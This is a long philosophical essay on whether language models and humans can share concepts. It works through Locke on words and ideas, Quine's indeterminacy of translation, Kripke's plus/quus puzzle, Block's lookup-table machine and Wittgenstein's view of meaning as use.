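# Can a machine's concepts be the same as a human's? Meaning, behaviour and the evidence

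## What it would mean to share a concept

A concept is whatever in a mind or machine lets it classify, draw inferences about and think about something, such as rabbits, justice or the colour red. People mostly assume that others who use a word as they do have the same concept. Language models are neural networks that engineers train to predict text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They now use most ordinary words much as people do, which makes that assumption harder to leave unexamined.

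Suppose a person and a language model both call a ripe tomato red. Both also say, correctly, that nothing is red and green all over, that red is closer to orange than to blue, and that a driver should stop at a red light. Neither makes a mistake about red, however many questions they answer. Their behaviour matches, where "behaviour" means anything an outside observer can record, such as words, gestures, choices and hesitations. It is still unclear whether they have the same concept of red, and what else would have to match before anyone could say that they do.

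The question is hard partly because philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) sets out three main views. Many cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, items in the head that stand for things. Other theorists take them to be abilities, such as telling cats from other animals and drawing inferences about cats. A third group takes them to be abstract objects, the meanings that different thinkers can grasp. The choice affects how we judge whether a model has the concept of red. If the concept is an ability to sort and infer, a model that does both correctly in every case meets most of the requirements. If it is a representation, we have to examine the model's internal workings. If it is an abstract meaning, we have to explain what grasping a meaning involves, and critics of this view regard "grasping" as an unexplained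 metaphor.

A word, unlike a concept, is a public sign, either a sound or a string of letters. One word can express many concepts. In *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, Roitblat (2024) counted 82 definitions of "strike" in his dictionary. Reference is the relation between a word or concept and the thing in the world it is about. For example, "red" refers to a colour that tomatoes and blood have.

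### Words as signs of ideas

In the late seventeenth century, Locke's *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* gave the classic statement of the problem of matching words to the thoughts behind them. Locke started from the fact that people cannot see each other's thoughts, so they needed outward signs. Spoken sounds served well because speakers can produce them quickly and in great variety. Sounds have no natural connection to ideas, or there would be only one language. Locke concluded that a word directly stands only for an idea in the mind of the person using it.

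Locke's example is gold. A child who has noticed only its bright yellow colour uses "gold" for that colour, even in a peacock's tail. Another speaker has noticed that gold is heavy, another that it melts, and another that a smith can hammer it into shape. They all use the word, and each can mean by it only his own idea. Yet speakers give their words what Locke called a "secret reference" to other people's ideas and to real things. They rarely check whether the ideas agree, and think it enough to use the word in the common way.

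We can observe whether two people use a word in the same way, but not whether they attach the same idea to it. More conversation can help with a word like "gold", because a child who takes it to mean only a shining yellow colour will eventually call part of a peacock's tail gold. Colour seems a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* quotes Locke's supposition that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. Both men would call the violet blue and pick out the same flowers, so nobody would ever find out. Locke thought it unlikely that people differ in this way, but he did not think anyone could prove that they don't.

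Locke also argued that words can teach a complex idea only to a listener who already has the simple ideas that compose it. A person who knows all the colours but has never seen a rainbow can learn what one is from a description. Simple ideas such as red have to come through the senses. In Locke's story, a studious blind man announces that he finally understands scarlet, which he says is like the sound of a trumpet. By this reasoning, a machine with only text would be in the blind man's position for every sense.

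Roitblat similarly holds that language models contain only statistical relations among words and that the listener supplies any meaning. He writes that communication succeeds when the listener recovers approximately the concepts that the speaker put into words. He bases his view of the models largely on how engineers build and train them. This is weaker support than it looks, because the training target only determines which outputs count as good. A network might produce those outputs through many different internal processes, and a description of the target does not reveal which one it uses.

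### Four respects in which concepts can match

Locke's "idea" combines what a concept applies to, its role in inference, its place among other concepts, and what it is like to have the experience connected with it. These can vary separately, as the concept of red illustrates.

One way to compare concepts is by what they apply to. A colour sensor on a canning line might match any worker in this respect, dividing tomatoes into red and green just as accurately. But the sensor infers nothing from a tomato being red, and its classification only determines which chute opens.

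What a concept applies to can also differ from what its owner applies it to. According to the entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a thinker can misclassify things, or even be badly wrong about a whole subject, like someone who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles, and still be thinking about that subject. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that around 8% of men of European descent have the condition, which makes them confuse red with brown, among other pairs. A colour-blind man who calls a brown jacket red has made a mistake about the jacket. He will normally accept the correction, which would make no sense if his word "red" also covered brown.

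People who have never seen a colour can still use colour concepts in inference. From "this is red all over", for example, they can conclude that the thing has a colour and that it is not green all over. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) compared how blind and sighted people understand colour. According to the National Eye Institute's account of the study, *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge* (2021), people born blind understood, much as sighted people did, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. This counts against the idea that a blind person can learn only isolated facts about colour, such as that tomatoes are red. It does not refute Locke's narrower claim that no description produces the sensation.

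People can also have an inference available without relying on it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately. When asked to sort the same foods into groups, they did not use colour.

A concept's place among other concepts is its nearness to some and distance from others. Someone might know that nothing is both red and green all over, or both red and orange all over, without knowing that orange is closer to red than green is. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people do know this. Nearby concepts also help to set a concept's boundaries. *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) gives the linguist Ferdinand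 de Saussure's example that "mutton" does not cover living sheep because English has "sheep" for those. Similarly, a speaker with a separate concept of orange may count fewer shades as red than a speaker without one.

Inference and place together are usually called conceptual role, and some theorists think most of meaning lies there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a defence of this view by Piantadosi and Hill, who point out that many human concepts, such as justice, prime number and quark, also lack direct grounding in perception. The evidence on colour is mixed for text-trained models. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* (2025) cites earlier work that found moderate agreement between such models' colour space and human colour perception for basic colour terms, but less agreement as descriptions grew more complex and subjective. *A Categorical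 Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that even a full match of roles would not be enough, because human conceptual roles themselves rest on bodily experience and social norms. Anyone who accepts that objection will want to know where a concept's role came from as well as what the role is.

People could also differ in what it is like to see red. In the modern version of Locke's case, one person sees ripe tomatoes the way everyone else sees grass, and grass the way everyone else sees ripe tomatoes. That person still calls tomatoes red and stops at red lights. They apply the word "red" to the same things as everyone else and draw the same ordinary inferences, but their experience is different.

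Locke may have been wrong to suppose that such a difference could stay hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that human colour space is asymmetrical. People can distinguish more steps of hue between red and blue than between yellow and green, and yellow is most vivid when light, while red and blue are most vivid when darker. If a person's colours were swapped but their eyesight was otherwise normal, careful questions about which shades look alike would expose the swap. Some philosophers answer that a creature with a more symmetrical colour space could still have an undetectable inversion. Hilbert and Kalderon deny that any possible colour space is symmetrical. If they are right, an experience is not fully independent of a concept's place among other concepts, and a detailed enough map of similarities would limit what the experience could be, though it would not establish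 that a machine with the same map has any experience.

### Sameness, similarity and correspondence

Even after we separate the respects in which concepts can be the same, claims that two people share a concept can differ greatly in strength. Goldstone and Rogosky imagine two people, John, who believes that mushrooms grow from seeds, and Joan, who believes that they grow from spores. They may not have exactly the same concept of mushrooms, but it is natural to say that John's is less informed than Joan's, which makes sense only if the two concepts correspond in some way.

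Strict sameness means that two thinkers have one and the same concept, with no difference in content. Margolis and Laurence explain how this is possible in separate minds by distinguishing a type from its instances. Two speakers who each say "chair" produce two instances of one type of word, and two minds could likewise contain two instances of one type of concept. It is harder to say what makes them instances of one type. If content is only reference, Joan and John share a concept, since both are thinking about mushrooms. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses terminology that is close to this view. It uses "concept" for the representation that refers and "conception" for the information that goes with it, so Joan and John could share a concept while their conceptions differ.

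Reference alone looks too coarse, though. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name the same man, yet a person can learn something from hearing that Orwell is Blair and nothing from hearing that Orwell is Orwell. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke turned this into a test: two concepts are distinct if replacing one with the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. At the other extreme, a theorist could count every belief about mushrooms as part of the concept's content. Then Joan and John would not share the concept, and neither would almost any other two people. Even John's own concept would change when he read a book on fungi.

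Similarity comes in degrees. Joan and John may agree that mushrooms have caps, grow well in damp ground and are sometimes poisonous, but disagree about whether they have seeds. Measuring their similarity requires choosing which beliefs to count and how heavily to weigh each. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this approach presupposes sameness, because the beliefs on which two people agree must be the same beliefs.

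Two concepts correspond when they are each other's best match across two systems, though they may differ in content. Whether they correspond depends on what else the systems contain. If Joan distinguishes mushrooms from toadstools and John does not, his single concept may be very similar to both of hers, but it can have only one best match. A small child's crude concept of a mushroom may correspond to a botanist's even though the two have little in common, if nothing else in either mind fits better. In the tomato case, the person's red and the model's red could correspond even if the model has no experience of red, and even though philosophers still dispute whether its word "red" refers to anything.

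### How a language model represents words

Before training, engineers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the text reads "a ripe tomato is red", training adjusts the numbers inside the model so that "red" becomes slightly more probable after "a ripe tomato is", and it repeats this process over an enormous quantity of text. Each token has its own list of numbers, called a vector, which training also adjusts. Words that occur in similar surroundings tend to end up with similar vectors. Goldstone and Rogosky describe an older method with the same effect, which gave "cocoon" and "butterfly" similar vectors because they occurred in similar surroundings. But words with opposite meanings can also occur in similar surroundings. As Roitblat points out, "won" and "lost" fit into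 many of the same sentences, so a model needs a good deal of varied text to tell them apart.

As a toy example of the comparison, suppose each vector had only two numbers, with red at (4, 3), orange at (3, 4) and green at (0, 5). The cosine, a common measure of similarity, multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results and divides by the lengths of the two vectors. All three vectors have length 5, so red and orange score (12 + 12)/25, or 0.96, and red and green score (0 + 15)/25, or 0.6. Rotating all the vectors together changes their numbers but not these scores, so the 4 in "red" means nothing by itself.

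Real models use vectors with hundreds or thousands of numbers, and their successive layers change a word's vector according to its context, so "red" gets different vectors in "red wine" and "red tape". *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes this as turning relations in human language into numerical relations inside the model. Specialists disagree about how much understanding this gives a model. In a 2022 survey reported in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the language-processing researchers thought that training on text alone could give a model more than a trivial understanding of language.

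Many current models also take images. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception* (2025) tested several on Ishihara plates, the dotted discs with hidden digits that opticians use to detect colour blindness. In a pilot study, all of the models correctly explained the plates' purpose. Models can also act through tools, searching the web or running programs and using the results. A model that calls a tomato red may therefore have processed many photographs of tomatoes, so Locke's blind man is no longer an exact comparison.

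### The kinds of evidence

Philosophers ask how far behaviour could settle, even in principle, whether a machine and a person share a concept. W. V. Quine argued that conflicting interpretations of a speaker can fit all the facts. Studies of people measure how much human concepts vary, which matters because a machine should not have to match a person more closely than another person does. Some researchers compare behaviour by asking people and models the same questions. Unsupervised alignment tries to match concepts from two systems without labels, using only the similarities among the concepts within each system. Other researchers measure patterns of activity inside a network and test whether changing a pattern changes what the model does.

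## Arguments that behaviour does not settle meaning

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine asked how much behaviour can reveal about meaning. He imagined a linguist trying to understand a language that no outsider has ever learned, with no interpreter, dictionary or related language to help him. The linguist must work out what sentences mean from what the speakers say and do and what happens around them. Quine called this task radical translation.

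Someone who chats with a language model in English is also translating, though her task seems much easier. She takes the model's "rabbit" to mean what her own "rabbit" means. Quine called this homophonic translation, and people do it so automatically that they rarely ask whether another translation would fit the words just as well.

### The linguist and the rabbit

A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess at what the whole utterance means. Waiting for more remarks is a poor way to test the guess. Suppose the language has three sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker who sees a white rabbit makes only one of these remarks at a time, so the linguist never learns that the speaker would also have accepted "Animal" whenever he said "Rabbit". The linguist therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" with different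 things in view and record whether the speaker agrees, disagrees or does neither.

For that, the linguist needs to tell yes from no. Gestures may mislead him. Quine noted that the Turkish gestures for yes and no are nearly the reverse of those in English-speaking countries. If the linguist's questions regularly get the answers "Evet" and "Yok", he can repeat the speaker's own remarks back to him. People usually agree with what they have just said, so if the speaker replies "Evet", it probably means yes. The linguist can also answer the speaker's remarks with each word in turn and see which one leaves the speaker calmer. These tests give him only a working hypothesis, which he may drop if his later translations go badly.

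He also has to check that the sight of a rabbit prompts the agreement. If a sentence means that someone is away tracking a giraffe, the speaker will agree to it all day, whatever the linguist shows him. So the linguist asks "Gavagai?" with no rabbit in sight, gets a no, lets a rabbit loose and asks again. If the answer changes to yes, the rabbit prompted it. Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, as a pair of sets of sensory stimulations, those that would prompt the speaker to agree and those that would prompt him to disagree. He chose stimulations rather than rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would also get a yes.

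Suppose the linguist establishes that "Gavagai" has the same stimulus meaning as "Rabbit". He can now translate the sentence, but he still does not know what the word in it applies to. It might apply to rabbits, to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life), or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear that is still on its rabbit. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are a rabbit stage and some undetached rabbit parts, so the speaker would answer yes and no on the same occasions whichever he meant. Quine added that "gavagai" might even name rabbithood, or the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits. A linguist who writes "rabbit" in his dictionary assumes that the speakers are enough like him to have a short word for the whole animal and none for its slices.

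### Pointing, and asking whether two things are the same

Pointing does not settle whether a word means a rabbit, a stage of a rabbit or a part of one, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of it and at some part of it. Touching the ear does not help either, because the ear belongs to both the rabbit and its present stage.

Ludwig Wittgenstein had raised a more general difficulty about gestures in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone points to two nuts and says "That is called two". The learner may suppose that "two" is the name of this particular pair of nuts, or of their colour. The teacher can say "This *number* is called two", but that helps only a learner who already understands "number". Wittgenstein also imagined a person who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist. Nothing in the shape of the hand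 shows that this is wrong. He thought pointing works among people who share a training and carry on from it in the same way, and Quine's linguist does not yet have this in common with the speakers.

The linguist might do better by touching the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" The ear and the foot are different parts of one rabbit, so a yes seems to show that "gavagai" means the whole animal. But he can ask this question only if he has already translated the words for "is the same as". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, those words might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". A speaker who was talking about parts would then also truthfully answer yes. A translator can keep an odd translation of "gavagai" by changing the translations of the words for identity, the plurals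 and the articles to match. Quine held that these words have to be translated together, and that there is more than one way to do it.

Quine thought some questions of translation were more settled than others. If adding a particle to short sentences turns speakers' agreement into disagreement, and vice versa, the particle expresses negation, and he saw nothing further to ask about it. Translations of whole sentences can also differ less when speakers' agreement with the sentences depends closely on what they can see.

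### Swapping what the names refer to

In *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, Reynolds says that Quine's favourite argument that nothing fixes what words refer to is a different one. It uses a proxy function, a rule that assigns each object a stand-in that no other object shares.

In a tiny world containing only a ripe tomato and a lime, "Alf" names the tomato, "Bea" names the lime, and the only predicate is "is red", which is true of the tomato. If the names are swapped, so that "Alf" refers to the lime and "Bea" to the tomato, and nothing else changes, "Alf is red" becomes false. To keep it true, the predicate has to change as well, so that "is red" is true of a thing exactly when the other thing is red. The predicate is then true of the lime, because the tomato is red, and false of the tomato, because the lime is not.

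| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation | Truth value under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alf is red" | The tomato is red | The lime is the stand-in for a red thing | True |
| "Bea is red" | The lime is red | The tomato is the stand-in for a red thing | False |
| "Something is red" | The tomato makes it true | The lime makes it true | True |
| "Everything is red" | The lime makes it false | The tomato makes it false | False |
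| "Alf is Bea" | The tomato is the lime | The lime is the tomato | False |

The trick works in general. If a name used to refer to the object *a*, and a predicate used to be true of the objects in the set *P*, then after the swap *f* the name refers to *f(a)* and the predicate is true of the objects in *f(P)*, the set containing *f(x)* for every *x* in *P*. Because *f* never sends two objects to the same object, *f(a)* is in *f(P)* exactly when *a* is in *P*, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences with "not", "and" and "or" also keep their truth values, since these words depend only on the truth of the simpler sentences. The same holds for sentences with "something" and "everything", because the swap uses every object once. For relations such as "is bigger than", we apply *f* to both objects in each pair.

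Under either interpretation, the speaker looks at the tomato and says "Alf is red", and he would say so on the same occasions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a geographical version by Quine's student Donald Davidson. If "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, then "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true.

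Many people will feel that this is cheating, because the speaker has seen the tomato and reacted to it, and may never have come across the lime. If a word can refer only to things that have the right causal connection to its use, the swapped interpretation is wrong. This requirement helps much less with "gavagai". *Gavagai again* (Williams 2007) points out that rabbit stages and rabbit parts are in the same places as rabbits, so an utterance causally connected to a rabbit is typically connected to them as well. But Williams does not think anyone can prove that the rabbit, stage and part interpretations agree on the truth of every sentence, as one can for the swap. Quine's followers therefore have a proof only for interpretations that fail the causal requirement.

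### Missing evidence and missing facts

These arguments could support either of two conclusions. The first is underdetermination, where the evidence fits several hypotheses although only one may be true. For example, an observer can't tell whether a coin in a locked safe lies heads or tails up, but it does lie one way up. The second is indeterminacy, where several interpretations fit all the facts, including undiscovered ones, so no fact makes one interpretation the right one.

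Better evidence might settle whether a language model's concept of red is the same as a person's if the answer is only underdetermined, but no evidence could settle it if the answer is indeterminate.

Quine claimed that meaning is indeterminate. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had only shown that evidence does not settle which theory of meaning is correct, which is true of theories in every science. Nobody infers from this that there is no truth about tables and trees, so Chomsky saw no reason to infer it about meaning. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the distinction between evidence not settling the truth and there being no truth to settle. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, Quine's argument grants that more than one theory of nature would fit all possible evidence. But even if we treat one of those theories as true, so that all the physical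 facts are settled, two translators who accept it can still attribute different theories to the same speaker, as long as both attributions fit what the speaker says in response to his surroundings. The translators disagree about no physical fact. Quine believed that physical facts fix every other fact, so he concluded that there was nothing for the translators to be right or wrong about.

The weak point in Quine's argument is that he counted only dispositions to speak, agree and disagree as physical facts about the speaker. He wrote that looking deep into the speaker's head would be inappropriate even if it were feasible, because he wanted the usage that speakers share, and each brain is wired in its own way. But two translators who agree about all of a man's possible answers could still disagree about how his brain produces them, and one of them could be wrong.

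Chomsky (1969) attacked this restriction in *Quine's Empirical Assumptions*. Nobody observes a disposition. A linguist hears some answers and postulates the disposition to explain them, just as he might postulate a grammar that the speaker knows. Chomsky saw no reason why the evidence should entitle the linguist to postulate a disposition but not a grammar, and he thought the grammar far more interesting. This is a good reply to the part of Quine's argument that depends on leaving out the brain, but it does not rule out the swap. A complete description of the speaker's brain would be the same whether we took "Alf" to refer to the tomato or to the lime, so anyone who wants to exclude the lime has to appeal to something else, such as the causal path from the tomato to the word.

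Peterson, in *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination*, describes critics who accept Quine's thesis but find it harmless, because they think it is only the usual underdetermination inside linguistics. Quine's defenders answer that in the scientific cases a fact makes one of the competing claims true, whether or not anyone can know it. Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, treats indeterminacy as a matter of degree and suspects that the degree is not very high. That seems a reasonable guess for Quine's example of "rabbit", where all the serious candidate meanings apply to things in the same place.

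### Plus and quus

Quine's linguist observes a speaker from outside. Saul Kripke argued that the speaker herself is no better placed to know what she means. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her earlier answers fit both functions, but if she meant quus, she should now say 5.

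The suggestion is absurd, but Kripke wanted to know which fact about her makes it false. Testing her on larger sums does not help, because the sceptic can raise the threshold to a number she has not reached. Kripke also let her search her own mind, but she never had a separate thought about 68 + 57. She may remember a general instruction, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But she has applied "count" to only finitely many heaps, so the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant a procedure that gives 5 when either original heap had 57 marbles or more. A mental picture of heaps or a feeling of confidence would fit both procedures.

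A natural answer is that she was disposed all along to say 125, and that meaning plus consists in having such dispositions. Kripke objected that her dispositions are limited, because some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. He also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes. A boy who regularly forgets to carry the one has dispositions that match some function other than addition, yet we say that he is adding badly, not that he is computing the other function well. His dispositions determine only what he will say, while what he means is supposed to determine what he ought to say.

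Kripke extended the problem to calculating machines. A calculator has a limited display and its parts wear out, so its physical behaviour never matches addition for all numbers. People call the deviations faults because its designer intended it to add. Appealing to the designer's intention is less convincing for a language model, since its engineers usually wrote it no rule for sums. Inspecting the network could still help. A step that checked whether a number was larger than 56 would support the sceptic, but his case would be much weaker if the network carried digits in the ordinary way at every length anyone could examine. To that extent the problem is one of underdetermination, which more evidence can reduce. But the network is also finite, so some sums are too large for its machinery to handle.

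Kripke's solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, gives up looking for a fact about an individual that settles what she means. A community says that she means addition when her answers agree with theirs often enough. By that standard, there would be a good case for saying the same of a model that adds reliably, provided the community was willing to include it. Many readers of Wittgenstein think Kripke misread him. They cite a passage in the *Investigations* where Wittgenstein says that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows itself in what people call following the rule and breaking it.

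### A lookup table that can hold a conversation

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) describes a machine that matches a person's behaviour in typed conversation but plainly works differently inside. Suppose that programmers have written out every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine searches for a stored conversation that opens with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it searches for a conversation that opens with those three lines and prints the fourth. It continues in this way and does nothing else. Judges would find its conversation as sensible as the programmers had made it. Block concluded that all the intelligence the machine displayed belonged to the programmers.

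Nobody could build this machine. If the judge had only 1,000 sensible remarks available at each turn, the machine would need 1,000 stored replies for the first turn, a million for the second and 10<sup>30</sup> for the tenth. Block's argument only needs the machine to be possible in principle, because his opponents claimed that intelligence consists in the capacity to converse sensibly, and one possible counterexample refutes such a claim. Some philosophers answer that nobody should trust intuitions about an object larger than the universe. The worry is fair, but the machine's method is easy to understand at any size, and it involves no more thought when the list is longer.

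A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers is far too small to store a reply for every conversation it could have, so it cannot be a pure lookup table and must produce most of its replies in some other way. Many other processes remain possible, and some may resemble human thought much more than others.

Block's example is a case of underdetermination, because the machine's behaviour does not distinguish it from a person but its internal workings do. Anyone who thinks the machine understands nothing therefore has a reason to reject Quine's rule against looking inside the head, and to examine a model's internal states as well as its outputs, as David Chalmers proposes for AI systems.

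### Attempts to narrow the choice

Davidson thought that interpreters could make progress by assuming that the speaker is rational and mostly sees the world as they do, an assumption known as the principle of charity. An interpreter who hears "Es regnet" does not know what the speaker believes or what his words mean, and she needs to know one to work out the other. So she assumes that his beliefs mostly match hers. If he says "Es regnet" whenever it rains near him, she credits him with the belief that it is raining and takes the sentence to be true exactly when it rains. She then checks whether her reading of the words also fits other sentences. Quine recommended something similar because he thought that, past a certain point, a bad translation is more likely than a silly speaker.

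The principle of charity rules out many bad interpretations but leaves some choices open. Suppose a woman calls emeralds blue. She may mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong about them. Davidson thought an interpreter could choose either reading, as long as the interpreter used it consistently, and he also accepted the swapped interpretations of "Rome". Unlike Quine, he did not draw a sceptical conclusion from this. The same temperature can be given as 25 degrees Celsius or 77 degrees Fahrenheit, and there is still a fact about how warm it is.

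This comparison works less well for the question of whether a machine has a person's concepts. The principle of charity is a method for interpreting someone who is already assumed to have beliefs. An interpreter who applied it to Block's lookup table would interpret the table as rational, truthful and well informed.

Gareth Evans, in a 1975 paper that Williams examines, challenged the translation of "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" by considering how the word combines with adjectives. If a brown rabbit has one white foot, the foot is a white undetached rabbit part. So if "gavagai" applies to such parts and the speakers' word for white applies to white things, they should agree to "white gavagai" when they see this brown animal. A translator might say that their word for white applies only to parts of white rabbits, but then it gives the wrong results for white houses. If he widens it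 to parts of any white thing, the speakers should again agree to "white gavagai", because the foot's toes are rabbit parts and also parts of a white thing, the foot.

Jerry Fodor added the case of an ear on a rabbit, which is an undetached part of a rabbit and, if a whole counts as a part of itself, also an undetached part of an ear. If we consistently interpret "rabbit" as "undetached rabbit part" and "ear" as "undetached ear part", the sentence "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" is therefore true, but speakers would reject it. Interpreting "rabbit" as "momentary rabbit stage" causes a problem with tense, because the stage now in view is not the one that was running a minute ago.

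These examples show that a translator cannot write "rabbit part" for "rabbit" without changing other entries in the dictionary. A translation that made those changes might still work, as Evans acknowledged at the end of his paper. Williams sets out to build such interpretations in detail for a fragment of English, with separate versions in which "rabbit" applies to animals extended through time, to instantaneous stages and to tiny parts. The version with stages uses a theory from metaphysics, according to which a present stage "was running" if a suitably related earlier stage ran.

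Evans's positive proposal holds up better than his counterexamples. He thought that a theory of a language should be simple, and that a word should apply to things whose boundaries its speakers respond to. People count rabbits, follow one behind a bush and recognise it when it comes out. They show no comparable interest in the boundaries of rabbit stages. Quine could reply that simplicity is a convenience for the translator, not a fact about the speaker. But the speaker does keep track of rabbits, and if his brain or a machine's network keeps one record for each rabbit and none for each stage, that is a fact about the speaker or the machine.

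David Lewis tried to use facts about the world to limit the choice of interpretation. His interpreter knew every physical fact about the speaker, but in the 1970s Lewis still conceded that a good grammar for "gavagai" could use either rabbits or time slices of rabbits. Hilary Putnam then used such swaps of reference in a general argument against the idea that the world itself gives words their reference. If someone insists that "Alf" must refer to whatever causes people to use it, Putnam's reply is that "causes" is another word in the theory, and an interpreter can give it a new reference too.

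Lewis replied, in papers of the 1980s, that the restriction can come from the properties themselves instead of anybody's words, because some properties are more natural than others. His example was gold, whose pieces are all of a kind. "Grue" applies to green things up to a certain time and to blue things afterwards, so grue things have no such unity. Lewis held that, of the interpretations that fit a speaker's use, the correct one gives words the most natural reference available. "Green" then means green instead of grue, "rabbit" means rabbits, and by the same reasoning "plus" should mean addition.

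The proposal is attractive because it matches what everyone believes about these words. However, Lewis treated naturalness as a basic fact with no further explanation, and a critic can fairly ask why the meaning of a speaker's words should depend on it. Naturalness also helps more with some concepts than with others. Samples of gold share an atomic structure, but red things vary much more physically, and surfaces that reflect light quite differently can look the same red to a person because of how human eyes work. A machine with other sensors might sort surfaces into more uniform groups than ours. If naturalness alone determined meaning, the machine's groups would be a better candidate for what "red" means than the groups people use.

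### The view that nothing is hidden

All these replies try to say what fixes meaning beyond the outward use of words. Wittgenstein thought that looking for such a thing was a mistake in an important class of cases. In the *Investigations* he imagined that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person says he knows what a beetle is only from looking at his own. The boxes might contain different things, or things that keep changing, and one might even be empty. If people still have a working use for the word "beetle", the thing in the box plays no part in that use, and the word does not name it.

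Wittgenstein was writing about sensations, especially pain. If Locke was right about words, "pain" would be each speaker's name for his own beetle. Wittgenstein accepted that people feel pain but denied that the word gets its meaning from each person privately attaching it to a feeling. Children learn it among people who fall over, cry, comfort each other and sometimes pretend to be hurt, and who correct them when they misuse it. On this view, two people whose colour experiences were inverted relative to each other could still mean the same thing by "red".

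Wittgenstein's notion of use included much more than producing suitable sentences, so a model that uses "pain" in sentences as people do does not necessarily mean what they mean. He spoke of language together with the actions it belongs to, such as fetching slabs for a builder. A chatbot that writes sympathetically about toothache takes part in some of these activities but not in others, such as holding a sore tooth or avoiding the dentist. His view therefore does not quickly settle whether the chatbot means what people mean, but it makes the question depend on how much of the practice the machine has joined rather than on what is inside it.

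Quine reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Ontological Relativity*, which *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) discusses, he attacked what he called "the myth of a museum", in which meanings are the exhibits, words are their labels, and changing languages only changes the labels. In the earlier *Word and Object*, he considered two men who would say exactly the same things in response to every possible stimulation, yet meant different things. He mentioned the objection that such a difference in meaning would be no difference at all. He then restated his thesis as a claim about rival translations that fit everything the men would say, instead of insisting on a hidden difference.

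Quine and Wittgenstein both denied that a word's meaning is a hidden object in the mind, but they drew different conclusions. For Wittgenstein, people who share a practice can be plainly right or wrong about what "rabbit" means. Quine thought that even once use is fixed, several translations are acceptable and people choose among them for convenience. On his view, it would be sensible to translate a model's "rabbit" as "rabbit" if that worked best in conversation, but it would make no sense to then ask whether the model *really* meant rabbits.

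Several critics, including John Searle and Simon Blackburn, object that Quine's argument about the linguist has an unacceptable consequence. It applies equally to neighbours and finally to oneself, so nobody would determinately mean rabbits rather than rabbit stages, even when thinking silently about a rabbit. Most people feel sure that they do mean rabbits. That feeling is some evidence against Quine, but Kripke's example should make us cautious, since the woman who adds 68 and 57 feels just as sure and cannot point to the fact that makes her right.

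### From "gavagai" to chatbots

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, apply Quine's argument to ChatGPT. They argue that its use of English is not enough to show that it means the same thing by its words as a friend would. Taking part in a conversation does not guarantee access to the concepts the other party has in mind. They propose that people should judge mutual understanding by "a shared conceptual structure" rather than by the performance of language.

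Rane and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. Its labels looked right on snowy pictures. In another of their examples, a young child watches an adult pour juice from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one and believes there is now more juice. The adult knows the amount is the same. The child and the adult use the same words about the same glasses, but Rane and colleagues say the child lacks the adult's concept of volume.

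Both cases are easier to settle than "gavagai". A photograph of a wolf on grass would show what the classifier had learned, and a few questions about juice would show what the child had learned. The hypotheses "wolf" and "snow" make different predictions, so the right test can separate them, whereas Quine said no test could separate rabbits from rabbit stages. Rane and colleagues take his lesson to be that language underdetermines meaning. If that is the whole lesson, learning more about a model's conceptual structure is a sensible response. But if Quine was right about indeterminacy, structure cannot settle meaning either. The swapped interpretation of "Alf" and "Bea" preserved every logical relation among the sentences, so even an exact match in structure between two systems could leave open which fruit their names referred to.

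The test that Rane and colleagues propose is in some tension with their goal. They want communication with AI systems to become "functionally equivalent" to communication among people, and a conversation with Block's table would meet that description for an hour. Conceptual structure can serve as a separate test only if researchers can measure it apart from how well the conversation goes. Rane and colleagues suggest comparing internal representations, for example by checking whether "man" relates to "king" inside a model as "woman" relates to "queen". They warn that such a match does not guarantee that the model uses the concepts in a human way. They also want stronger proof from a machine than from another person, because people can usually assume that other people, unlike a chatbot, have bodies and experiences similar to their own.

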